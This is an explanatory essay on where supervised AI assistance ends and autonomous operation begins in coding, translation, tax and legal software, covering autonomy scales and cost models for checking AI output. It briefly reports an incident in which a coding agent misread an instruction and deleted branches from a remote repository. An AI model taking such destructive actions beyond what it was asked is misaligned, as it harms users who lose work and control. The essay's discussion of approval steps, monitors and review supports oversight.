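# Where supervised AI assistance ends and autonomous operation begins in professional software

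## Four kinds of professional software and the point at which a person checks the work

Much of the software that programmers, translators, tax preparers and lawyers use now contains a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to generate new text, including computer code. The software can draft a function, a translated manual, a tax return or a court brief. In some products a person reads the draft and decides whether to use it, while in others the draft goes straight into use.

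In *supervised assistance*, a person examines the output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. In *autonomous operation*, the output takes effect without a person examining it first. *Release* is the act that puts output into effect, such as merging code into a shared program, delivering a translation, or filing a tax return or legal brief. The distinction depends on whether a person examines the output before release, not on how much of the work the software does. Software that writes an entire tax return is therefore assistance if an accountant reviews the return before filing it, while a mail filter that deletes spam before anyone sees it operates autonomously, even though its task is small.

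### Code completion

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, displays dimmed text at the cursor while a programmer types. The text can complete the line or supply a whole block of code. The programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion or Escape to dismiss it, and can use other keys to accept only the next word or line. *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, a tutorial for the code editor Visual Studio Code, has readers try this on a function that adds up a list of numbers, then run the function on three lists whose sums they already know. No suggestion enters the file until the programmer accepts it, and GitHub's *Application card* for the feature makes users responsible for checking suggestions before accepting them.

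After a programmer accepts the code, it is still only in a file on their machine. To add it to the shared program, the programmer usually opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read line by line, comment on and approve. The code is released when someone with permission merges the request. Two people can therefore check a line written by a language model, though the first may have pressed Tab after a glance and the second may not know which lines a model wrote. Teams decide how strict the second check is. A project can require approvals, but GitHub lets owners and administrators merge without one.

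### Machine translation with post-editing

Translation software splits a document into segments, usually sentences, and a machine translation system proposes a translation of each. A human translator then corrects the proposals, a step called post-editing. The international standard for post-editing (ISO, 2017) distinguishes full post-editing, which aims for a text comparable to a human translation, from light post-editing, which aims only for a comprehensible one. The post-editor has to keep track of the source, the machine's version and the final version. In Trados Studio, a widely used translation editor, the suggestion appears in a cell, where the translator edits it and presses Ctrl+Enter to confirm it, according to the instructions in Tilde's *Translate*.

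Release means delivery to the client, normally by a project manager. Before delivery, the manager confirms that the job meets its specifications, a step ISO calls verification. This is a narrower task than comparing the translation with the source, and a manager who cannot read the target language could do it. The comparison therefore depends on the post-editor, whose confirmations are weak evidence of a check. On the translation platform Taia, a segment the translator leaves unchanged from the AI's version still gets the status "Confirmed", so the record does not show whether the translator considered it carefully or skipped it.

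The 2017 standard assumed that no machine output equals a human translation. ISO is now revising it. The German standards body DIN (2026) published the draft for comment in September, and its title uses the broader phrase "non-human translation output".

### Tax preparation software

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) divides the filing of a US income tax return into three steps: collecting documents, such as the W-2 form on which an employer reports wages; entering the figures into tax software; and calculating the return. A component called a tax engine does the calculation and produces a file in the format that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires, along with a PDF for people to read. The preparer sees the entry screens, any warnings and the finished form. The return is released when a professional preparer files it with the client's authorisation, or when a taxpayer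 working alone files it.

With conventional tax software, a person collects the documents and types in the data. TaxGPT's Tax Prep Agent, launched in March 2026, does both. It is an *agent* in the technical sense, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal. Bramwell (2026) reports in *TaxGPT Releases Autonomous Tax Workflow Agent* that the agent pulls W-2s, other income forms and spreadsheets from the firm's folders, opens the firm's existing tax software in a browser, enters the data, runs the software's diagnostics and flags whatever needs human judgment. A second agent compares the source documents with the prepared return and lists the items most sensitive in an audit. A certified public accountant then signs off.

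TaxGPT's agent, which the company markets as autonomous, is supervised assistance as long as the accountant really examines the return before filing. The agent prepares the whole return on its own, so the accountant has to decide which documents to open when checking it, whereas an accountant who typed in the figures would already have seen them all.

The vendor TaxGPT projects that a 20-person firm with 2,000 returns a season would save 45 minutes on each Form 1040, the standard individual return, or 1,500 hours if all the returns were 1040s. It also projects that the firm could review five times as many returns, though that figure depends on how closely the accountants read. A former IRS commissioner, writing in The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, warns of "control dilution", in which the formal sign-off procedure stays the same while each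 return gets less scrutiny.

### Legal research and drafting tools

A legal research tool searches a database of statutes and court decisions and writes an answer to a lawyer's question, with citations. Drafting tools write contract clauses, letters or briefs, often inside the word processor. The lawyer sees fluent text in the profession's usual form, and in many products each citation links to the decision. The lawyer, or an assistant on the lawyer's instruction, releases the document by sending it to a client or the other side, or by filing it with a court under the lawyer's name.

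A lawyer checking such a draft can confirm in seconds that a cited decision exists. Finding out whether the decision supports the sentence that cites it takes longer, because the lawyer has to read it and look for later rulings that overturned it. Omissions are even harder to check for. If the draft leaves out a decision that goes against the client, it contains no link to that decision, and the lawyer has to repeat much of the research to rule out such an omission.

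### What a check costs and what an error costs

*Verification cost* is the time, money and expertise needed to find out whether an output is right. As the legal example suggests, it can vary widely within one document. On a tax return, comparing the wage line with a W-2 takes moments, while deciding whether a home office qualifies for a deduction takes knowledge of tax law and more facts from the client. Buyers of translations often cannot verify the work without paying a second translator.

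*Error cost* is the loss that a wrong output causes after release, including any time and money spent undoing it. A bug in a small internal tool may waste an afternoon. A tax preparer can amend a wrong return, but by then the client may owe penalties and interest. If a translation error puts the wrong dose in a medicine leaflet, correcting the leaflet does not help a patient who has already taken that dose.

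The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer, human or automated, detects. Suppose a machine-translated manual has 1,000 segments, of which 50 are wrong, and the post-editor corrects 40. The catch rate is 80 percent, and ten errors reach the client. Now suppose a better translation system gets only 20 segments wrong, but the post-editor has come to expect good output, reads faster and corrects ten. The catch rate falls to 50 percent, and ten errors still reach the client. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, and it can cancel some or all of the gain from a better machine.

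*Accountability* means that a person or firm must answer for an output and bear the penalties or losses if it is wrong. In tax work, where professional rules require review, it falls first on the preparer. The Tax Adviser lists malpractice claims over returns that a preparer "signed but did not fully verify", and adds that the law is unclear on how responsibility is divided between preparer and software vendor. Ojeda (2026), in *When AI Starts Taking Action*, holds that assistance, delegation and autonomous execution make different demands on accountability. Accountability gives someone a reason to pay for checking, but it does not make a reviewer better at finding errors, and it can fall on someone who never had time to check.

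### When the person looks

*Approval before each action* applies mainly to agents. The agent shows the user a permission prompt and waits for an answer. This matters most when an action has effects outside the draft, because reviewing the finished work later won't recall an email or restore a deleted file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from the company's incident log in which its coding agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote repository.

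*Review of a finished product* happens once, just before release, as when a colleague reads a pull request or an accountant checks a tax return prepared by TaxGPT. It interrupts people far less than constant prompts, but the reviewer sees only the result and has to reconstruct how it was produced.

Approval and review both happen before release, so both are supervised assistance. *Sampling afterwards* is a way of overseeing autonomous operation. A translation firm might release everything and then have a translator read one segment in twenty. About 95 percent of the errors would remain in the released text, but the firm could estimate its error rate and decide whether to keep working this way. Sampling suits large numbers of similar outputs where an error does little harm, so it doesn't suit a lawyer filing a single brief.

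*Monitoring with the power to stop* also lets the machine act first. A person watches the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. Stepping in can affect only the remaining steps, and only if the person notices the problem in time. Software can do part of the watching. In the mode that Anthropic describes, a second model blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over. Researchers have proposed finer distinctions, including a scale with five roles for the user of an agent.

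### One product on both sides of the line

Most of the products above can work either as supervised assistants or autonomously. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can stop for approval before most commands or run with nearly all prompts off, and recent versions start in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. OpenAI's Codex has a similar range of settings. A single session can also combine supervised and autonomous work. An agent may run hundreds of commands on a programmer's machine without anyone checking them first, then submit its code in a pull request for a colleague to read before it is merged.

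The merge has settings too. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when Copilot's agent writes a pull request in a project that requires approvals, a reviewer other than the person who requested the work must approve it. Automated workflows, which run tests and may have access to passwords, wait by default until a person presses a button. GitHub has since made both safeguards adjustable. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting in March that removes the wait. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an option in September that lets administrators count Copilot's approval towards the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths, so a team could let Copilot approve changes to documentation but still require a person to approve changes to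 the code that handles payments.

In translation software, a person may check one sentence and not the next. The translation platform Phrase gives each segment a score from 0 to 100, which predicts how a human reviewer would rate it under a standard scheme for scoring translation errors. A project manager can set Phrase to confirm every machine-translated segment above a chosen score automatically, and to mark the job as completed as soon as the machine has filled it in. The default threshold is 100. Lowering it to 90 lets more sentences through without human review, even though the translation system hasn't changed. Because the score is a model's estimate, a wrong sentence can score high, and a translator may never read it.

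### Why nobody checks a compiler

Unsupervised automation is much older than language models. A compiler turns programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run, and hardly any programmer reads those instructions. Compilers have bugs, but they apply fixed rules, so the same code with the same settings ordinarily gives the same result. Their developers also test those rules on large collections of programs before releasing a new version.

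People come to trust tax engines in much the same way. Bock and colleagues put the federal and state income tax rules at more than 75,000 pages of English prose, which programmers must turn into code. The IRS has no engine to supply the right answers, and companies have built only about a dozen. At Column Tax, the company behind the paper, human experts write test returns for the engine, so the expensive checking happens in advance. Once the engine correctly adds the wages from two W-2s, it does so for every client with two W-2s, and no preparer needs to redo the sum.

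A language model's success on one return is much weaker evidence about the next than a tax engine's, because the model generates its answer from probabilities and the same request can produce different results. Bock and colleagues ran 2025 models four times on each test return and found them inconsistent from run to run. In one example, the model calculated the tax for a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000. It applied the tax brackets, 10 percent up to $16,550 and 12 percent above it, and arrived at $2,789. At that income the IRS requires a lookup table, which gives a single figure for each $50 band, and the correct figure is $2,792. The model's working looked orderly and its answer was plausible. A tax engine with this fault would make the same mistake every time, so one test case would expose it. GitHub warns that generated code can also appear valid but be wrong or miss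 what the programmer intended.

Later models are much more capable, and fixed rules are not strictly necessary for unchecked use. People do not check compiler output because they have good evidence that errors are rare. Equally good evidence about a language model, on the same kind of work, would be a reason not to check its output either. Fixed rules make that evidence easier to gather. Without them, a firm can use a test to estimate how many tax returns will be wrong, but it will not know which ones.

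Many products now combine the two kinds of program. TaxGPT's agent enters figures into conventional tax software, which does the arithmetic as before. The new risk is that the agent misreads a document. If it takes the wrong wage from a W-2, the software will do correct arithmetic on the wrong number, and The Tax Adviser warns that such errors can pass into the return without triggering any obvious flag. The accountant can safely skip rechecking the arithmetic but still has to check the agent's figures against the W-2.

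## Scales that grade how much the software does on its own

TaxGPT's use of the word "autonomous" does not distinguish an agent that waits for an accountant's signature from one that files by itself. Engineers have been developing finer scales since the 1970s, first for underwater robots and later for cars, medical software and AI agents.

### Ten levels for a single decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control vehicles and mechanical arms under the sea from a distance. Nobody could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such work. They therefore looked at arrangements in which an operator hands part of the job to a computer and then watches over it. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the common view that a system was either automated or not. Johnson, Bradshaw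 and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce the condensed form in which most people know the scale:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
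8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The step from Level 5 to Level 6 matters most for the line between assistance and autonomy. If the operator has left the room, a Level 5 system waits indefinitely, while a Level 6 system waits for a while and then goes ahead, whether or not anyone has looked.

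Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale to apply to "a single elemental decisive step", according to the title of their original three-page table. Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers stretched it to cover whole jobs. To show the problem, they cite entrants in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars, that could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. One could call such a car semi-autonomous at driving or fully autonomous at road-following. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is narrow enough. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

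### Four functions, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For instance, a legal research tool finds and summarises court decisions with little help, but leaves the lawyer to choose the argument and file the brief.

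The model is also meant to help designers choose a level of automation. They should first consider how a level would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes a person's work as well as replacing some of it, as when an accountant checks figures instead of typing them in.

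Separate grades can still mislead when one function affects another. Johnson and colleagues consider a computer that only fetches options and leaves the choice to a person, which would be graded as a low level of automation. But if the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn about them, the computer has made much of the decision. A legal research tool does this when it leaves out an unfavourable ruling, even though the lawyer appears to decide everything.

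### Who has to watch the road

The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, defines six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), starting with Level 0 for no automation. At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At both levels the driver still has to watch the road and supervise. At Level 3 the car does the whole driving task under set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway, and the person must be ready to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car can bring itself to safety if something fails, so it needs no one on standby while those conditions hold. A Level 5 car can do the same without being limited to set conditions.

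The important change comes between Levels 2 and 3, when the job of noticing that something is wrong passes from the driver to the car, which must then ask the driver to take over. According to a chart that Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) printed for SAE, people using Level 2 features are driving even when their feet are off the pedals.

SAE grades the feature in use, not the vehicle, so one car can operate at Level 2 in town and Level 3 in a traffic jam. Software with several modes likewise needs a grade for each mode. The joint edition by ISO and SAE International (2021) also lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms.

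The comparison between driving and professional paperwork is limited because a car's steering takes effect at once, leaving no draft for the driver to review and approve. A Level 2 driver monitors a machine that has already acted, and can stop it. SAE calls this driver support, but an AI tax agent that worked the same way would file returns while the accountant watched.

### Medical software, sorted by its output

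The American Medical Association maintains the codes US physicians use to report their services, and it needed consistent terms for services that involve AI. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts software by what it produces. *Assistive* software supplies relevant data without calculating a score or drawing a conclusion, and a physician must interpret the data and write the report. *Augmentative* software produces something new from the data, such as a risk score or an index, but does not interpret the data independently. *Autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches clinical conclusions without a physician involved at that stage.

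The previous edition, the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), includes examples that list an estimate of blood flow in the coronary arteries as augmentative and a form of retinal imaging as autonomous.

The AMA divides its autonomous category into three levels. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must decide whether to implement it. Level II software gives the physician a reasonable opportunity to stop the recommended action before it happens, for instance through an alert. Level III software starts managing the patient's treatment automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes, although a physician still has to review its performance over time.

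Much of the software the AMA calls autonomous therefore still depends on a physician. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group behind the taxonomy, said in an AMA article that autonomous devices would remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". The AMA uses "autonomous" to describe how the software reaches its conclusion and a Roman numeral to show what happens next, so a hospital that reads only the word will misjudge how much its physicians still have to do.

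### Five roles for the user of an agent

These older scales are hard to apply to an agent that works for an hour, takes hundreds of steps and occasionally asks a question. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) built a scale for such agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and they name each level after the user's role. To compare the levels fairly, they give one agent the same model, tools and computer at every level, and the same request, which is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

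At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and asks the agent for help. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code, as GitHub's code completion product does. It may propose actions but takes them only after the user approves. Feng and colleagues consider this level well suited to high-stakes expert work, where mistakes are expensive and someone may face legal consequences.

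At Level 2, *collaborator*, the user and the agent share the work. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the tasks, perhaps keeping the data analysis and leaving the reading to the agent. Both add their findings to a shared document. The user can change the agent's contributions or take over its part at any time, for example if it starts citing papers that do not exist.

At Level 3, the agent leads and the user becomes a *consultant*. The user can comment on the plan, answer questions, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit the output directly or take control. To remove a step, for example, the user has to ask the agent to rewrite the plan.

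At Level 4 the user is an *approver*, and the agent contacts them only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. The agent displays its plan but does not wait for comments. For example, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, whereas a Level 4 agent picks a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm it. Feng and colleagues recommend Level 4 for jobs with many low-stakes decisions. They leave open how to stop users from approving actions without thinking, and how an agent can reliably identify consequential actions.

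The *observer* at Level 5 can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot give the agent any input. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think it may be justified when the agent works in a closed environment, or when the material is so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

### Autonomy as a design choice

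Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that its capabilities alone don't determine this. A very capable agent can stop for permission before every action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. They also separate autonomy from *agency*, which in practice depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. The distinction helps in assessing the consequences of errors, because an unsupervised agent can do much less damage if it has no access to email or a client's bank account.

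The adjustable settings in Claude Code and Phrase support the claim, except that the user or a project manager often chooses the setting instead of the developer.

Morris and colleagues (2023) tie autonomy more closely to capability. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their scale, higher levels of autonomy become attainable as AI grows more capable and more general. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' position, because better models make more levels sensible for a given job, but somebody still has to pick one. The two scales use similar terms differently, since Morris and colleagues name the AI's role and Feng and colleagues name the user's. "AI as a consultant" ranks below "AI as a collaborator" on the Morris scale, while the user as a consultant ranks above the user as a collaborator on the Feng scale. Anyone comparing two vendors' claims has to find out which scale each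 vendor used.

Some organisations have begun to build on the five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations create internally, adopts them and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. An outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would run private tests and then issue the certificate or request changes. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool, such as the ability to alter a database.

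Certificates could help people who combine several agents. A system of only Level 1 agents would stall because each would wait for instructions, and a system of only Level 5 agents could be hard to steer or audit.

Feng and colleagues sketch an *assisted evaluation* to determine an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and counts as Level 5 if it reaches a chosen accuracy. If it doesn't, a user gives approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches the target. The least involvement the agent needs to reach the target determines its level.

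This procedure is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate. A tax agent that gets many returns wrong, and accepts advice but never waits for it, would reach the accuracy target only with a user's help, so it would receive a low autonomy level. Yet in daily use it would file wrong returns without asking anyone. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs, but a buyer also has to know how much help it will wait for.

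Certificates pose two further problems for professional software. A certificate that states a maximum level of autonomy would rate a tool with many settings by its most permissive one, which reveals little about how a particular firm runs it. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so an agent whose every action needs approval could hold a Level 4 certificate even if no person ever saw its work.

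### One tax return on every scale

Suppose an agent collects a client's documents, enters the figures, chooses the filing status and works out which deductions to claim, all without asking any questions. It then shows a finished return with a "File" button, and sends the return to the IRS when the preparer clicks it. The driving and medical scales were not made for tax software, so their grades apply to it only by analogy.

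| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5 of 10 | The agent files only if the preparer approves |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High for acquiring, analysing and carrying out; middle for deciding | The software does the work of all four functions, but the preparer can refuse |
| SAE International | Level 2 or Level 3 | Level 2 if the preparer has to look for errors, Level 3 if the agent has to flag them |
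| AMA | Autonomous, Level I | The agent reaches its own conclusions, and a person accepts or rejects them |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 of 5 | The agent contacts the preparer only for approval |

All of these grades leave the preparer with something to do. The same button puts the agent halfway up one scale, near the top of another and in the AMA's highest category, so the grades are closer together than they look.

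The scales differ more clearly when the software changes slightly. Suppose the agent now files the return after 24 hours unless the preparer objects. That moves it from Level 5 to Level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and from Level I to Level II on the AMA's. It has no obvious place on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the approver has to say yes and the observer can only switch the agent off. The SAE grade need not change, even though a return can now reach the IRS unread, because the preparer may have the same duty to look for errors as before.

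Now suppose the button stays, but the agent pauses halfway to ask whether the client uses the home office only for work. Feng and colleagues would move the agent towards Level 3, because the preparer now contributes knowledge as well as approval. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the filing step is still at Level 5. The question could prevent an error that the preparer would probably miss on the finished form.

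The five user roles also do not settle whether anyone checks the work before release, because the grade depends on where the task ends, as it did with the road-following cars. If an agent's task ends with a finished tax return, it can prepare the return at Level 5, with no input from anyone, and an accountant can still read every line before filing. If the task includes filing, the same arrangement is Level 4.

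### The approver who never reads

Two firms could use this agent with the same settings. At one, the preparer compares every W-2 with the return before clicking, while at the other, the preparer clicks through forty returns in half an hour. Both firms get the same grade on every scale in the table because the software is the same. But nobody at the second firm examines the returns before release, so in practice the agent operates autonomously there.

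SAE acknowledges this limit. In their joint edition, ISO and SAE International explain that a person's "role" is the one the system is designed for them to have, whatever they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Feng and colleagues come close to the same difficulty in an example about agents that earn money. If a Level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a Level 5 agent does alone, they write, the two carry similar risks. Measuring how often people approve, and how many errors they catch when they look, requires usage records and experiments. Some legal tests of automated decisions also depend on the review itself, not only on the system's design.

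A good reply in defense of design grades is that buyers can inspect a product's approval steps before signing a contract, and regulators can do so before allowing a sale, but neither can inspect how attentive future users will be. The AMA makes a similar case in *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, arguing that stable terms help physicians see how much oversight a product needs and help insurers match payment to the software's role. The AMA's panel has accepted 43 codes under its taxonomy, so people evidently find the categories usable.

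Grading by design also keeps it clear who is responsible. If the grade depended on behaviour, a driver could turn a Level 2 car into a Level 3 car by looking away, and nobody would then have the job of watching the road. Similarly, the preparer at the second firm has neglected a duty that the design clearly assigned. A design can also make supervision impossible. If the agent sends returns to the IRS as soon as it finishes them, even the most careful preparer cannot check them first.

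So a design grade is worth having, but it shows only how much supervision is possible. Buyers could learn more from the design itself than from its level number. Johnson and colleagues suggest listing what each party needs from the other at every step. In their example, a person approving an action needs to know the reasoning behind it and how confident the computer is. For the tax agent, that would mean showing the W-2 next to the wage figure, the reason for the chosen filing status and the entries the agent was unsure about. A "File" button gets Level 4 with or without this information on the screen, but the preparer is much more likely to find a mistake when it is there.

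## Decision models of when checking is worth its cost

An accountant who approves forty tax returns in half an hour may be neglecting a duty, but reading every line could cost more than it saves if the returns are almost always right and the rare mistakes are cheap to fix. Decision models make this comparison explicit by combining the probability of an error with the cost of each outcome to find the choice with the lowest average cost.

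### When software should act without asking

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a simple rule of this kind while working on LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a message seemed to propose a meeting, LookOut could fill in a calendar entry. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help.

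Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants help, and C the cost of acting when the user does not, each compared with doing nothing. Acting gains pB − (1 − p)C on average, which is positive when

p > C/(C + B)

If a wanted calendar entry saves one minute and an unwanted one wastes three, LookOut should act only when p is above 75 percent. Interrupting someone deep in another task raises C, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more when the software does nothing, which raises B and lowers the threshold.

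Horvitz then adds the option of asking the user first, which gives the rule two thresholds. Suppose a question takes the user six seconds whatever the answer, and the other figures stay the same. LookOut should do nothing when p is below 10 percent, act when p is above about 97 percent, and ask in between, which is where an agent's permission prompt belongs.

In Horvitz's rule, acting "rightly" means doing something the user wants, which is different from producing correct output. LookOut displayed its entry for the user to edit and save, so it was supervised assistance even when it acted unasked. The same arithmetic applies to release, but C is often much larger. If delivering a machine-translated sentence unread saves 30 seconds, and a wrong one wastes a net ten minutes, unread delivery is worthwhile only if the sentence has more than about a 95 percent chance of being right. If a wrong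 sentence wastes ten hours, the chance must be more than 99.9 percent.

An earlier version of the rule comes from pattern recognition. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) worked out when a recognition system should decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) restates Chow's rule, under which the system should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. If a person handles the rejected cases, that cost is mostly the person's time.

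Franc and colleagues note that the cost of abstaining can be hard to define, for example when it is in different units from the cost of an error. Instead of defining that cost, a firm can set the error rate it will tolerate among accepted outputs, or the share of outputs it needs to accept. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the firm ranks outputs by expected loss and rejects those above a cut-off. Phrase's adjustable score for machine-translated segments works as such a cut-off.

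These models depend on good probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data.

### Delegation and checking as one choice

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person finds the error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) therefore models a worker who decides whether to use the AI and how hard to check its output.

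The worker chooses d, the probability of delegating a task to the AI, and s, the effort that goes into checking the result, both between 0 and 1. The detection function, φ(s), gives the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that the worker finds at that effort. It starts at zero and rises with effort, but by less and less, because a quick look finds the obvious mistakes and the rest take more work. Workers differ in how many errors they find with the same effort, an ability Huang and colleagues call verification reliability. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

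Let e be the AI's error rate and w the probability that the worker gets the task right by hand. A task can succeed because the worker did it correctly, because the AI did, or because the worker found the AI's error and then redid the task correctly:

probability of success = (1 − d)w + d(1 − e) + d × e × φ(s) × w

Let R be the cost of doing the task by hand, A the cost of running the AI and V(s) the cost of checking. Then:

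total cost = (1 − d)R + d[A + V(s) + e × φ(s) × R]

Finally, let L be the full difference to the worker between success and failure. Huang and colleagues define the *verification surplus* as the amount that checking adds, on average, to the value of a delegated task:

Φ(s) = e × φ(s) × (w × L − R) − V(s)

The first part of Φ(s) is the gain from finding and fixing errors, and the second is the cost of looking for them. A worker who delegates should choose the effort that maximizes Φ(s), or not check at all if no effort makes it positive.

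### Why small differences change the whole workflow

With s fixed, the worker's payoff is linear in d. If delegating one task in ten is better than delegating none, delegating all of them is better still, so the best d is always 0 or 1. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. Similarly, when a worker's ability to find errors crosses a threshold, the best choice may switch from manual work with no checking to delegation with substantial checking.

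The step from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual in the basic model, because the optimal checking effort starts at zero and grows. The jump in d disappears if delegation becomes more costly the more a worker relies on it. Huang and colleagues test that version and find a region where the worker delegates only some of the tasks.

The worker's best choice can harm the employer, because the two value success and effort differently. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand and the AI 65 percent. Succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer gives the worker's effort only 30 percent of the weight the worker does. A worker who puts 2 units of effort into each task and is poor at finding errors gains 0.6 units by delegating without checking, because this saves 2 units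 of effort and loses 1.4 in expected success. The employer loses 2.6 units in expected success and saves 0.6 in effort, so it is 2 units worse off.

A better AI can produce worse results for the employer. A worker who spends only 1 unit per task would still do the work by hand, because delegating to this AI saves 1 unit but has an expected loss of 1.4. If the AI's success rate rises to 70 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.7 and the worker delegates. The share of tasks done correctly then drops from 75 to 70 percent, even though the worker has made no mistake in reasoning.

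Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from records of clinicians diagnosing patients with and without AI. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7 percent of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8 percent, and the clinician using the AI did so in 39.5 percent, taking about a third less time than without it. The model implies that the clinician caught only 9.3 percent of the AI's errors and would do better working without it. But this estimate is very rough, because the gap between 36.8 and 39.5 percent is a single case. Huang and colleagues present the analysis as a demonstration of the method rather than a test of the theory.

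### A worked example

Suppose an agent prepares tax returns, and an accountant can check one in 15 minutes or do one by hand in an hour. Assume for now that the accountant's own work is always right, so w = 1. Write c for the catch rate and V for the cost of a check. The verification surplus is then positive when

e × c × (L − R) > V

If 2 percent of the agent's returns are wrong and the accountant catches 80 percent of those, the accountant finds one error in every 62.5 returns. Finding that error takes 15.6 hours of checking, and redoing the return takes another hour. Checking is worthwhile only if an uncaught error would take up more than about 16.6 hours of the accountant's time, or cost the equivalent in money. With an error rate of 10 percent, the threshold falls to about 4.1 hours.

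The catch rate matters just as much. If 2 percent of returns are wrong and the accountant catches 13.6 percent of the errors, the rate found in an experiment on reviewers, the accountant has to check about 368 returns to find one error. Checking is then better than filing the returns unread only if a missed error would lead to more than about 93 hours of lost time.

Doing the return by hand is the third option, and adding it to the comparison changes the picture:

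| Error rate | Catch rate | File unread if an error costs | Check if an error costs | Do by hand if an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | under 16.6 hours | 16.6 to 183.5 hours | over 183.5 hours |
| 10% | 80% | under 4.1 hours | 4.1 to 33.5 hours | over 33.5 hours |
| 2% | 13.6% | under 50 hours | never | over 50 hours |

With the low catch rate, checking is never the best option. Whenever the loss from an error is large enough to justify a check, the accountant would do better to prepare the return without the agent. This result depends on the assumption that the accountant makes no errors when working manually. If 1 percent of the accountant's own returns were wrong, checking would become the best choice when the loss from an error is between about 94 and 102 hours.

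The example also leaves out false alarms. If the accountant wrongly rejects 5 percent of the correct returns and spends an hour redoing each, the average check takes about three minutes longer, and the first threshold rises from 16.6 to 19.7 hours.

The calculation works better for parts of a return than for the whole. Comparing the wage line with the client's W-2 might take one minute and catch 95 percent of the errors there. If the line is wrong on 1 percent of returns and takes two minutes to correct, the check saves time on average when a missed error would take up more than about 107 minutes later. An accountant could sensibly check the wages on every return while leaving harder items unread on most of them. How long such checks take depends on the profession and its methods.

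### Paying people to look for rare errors

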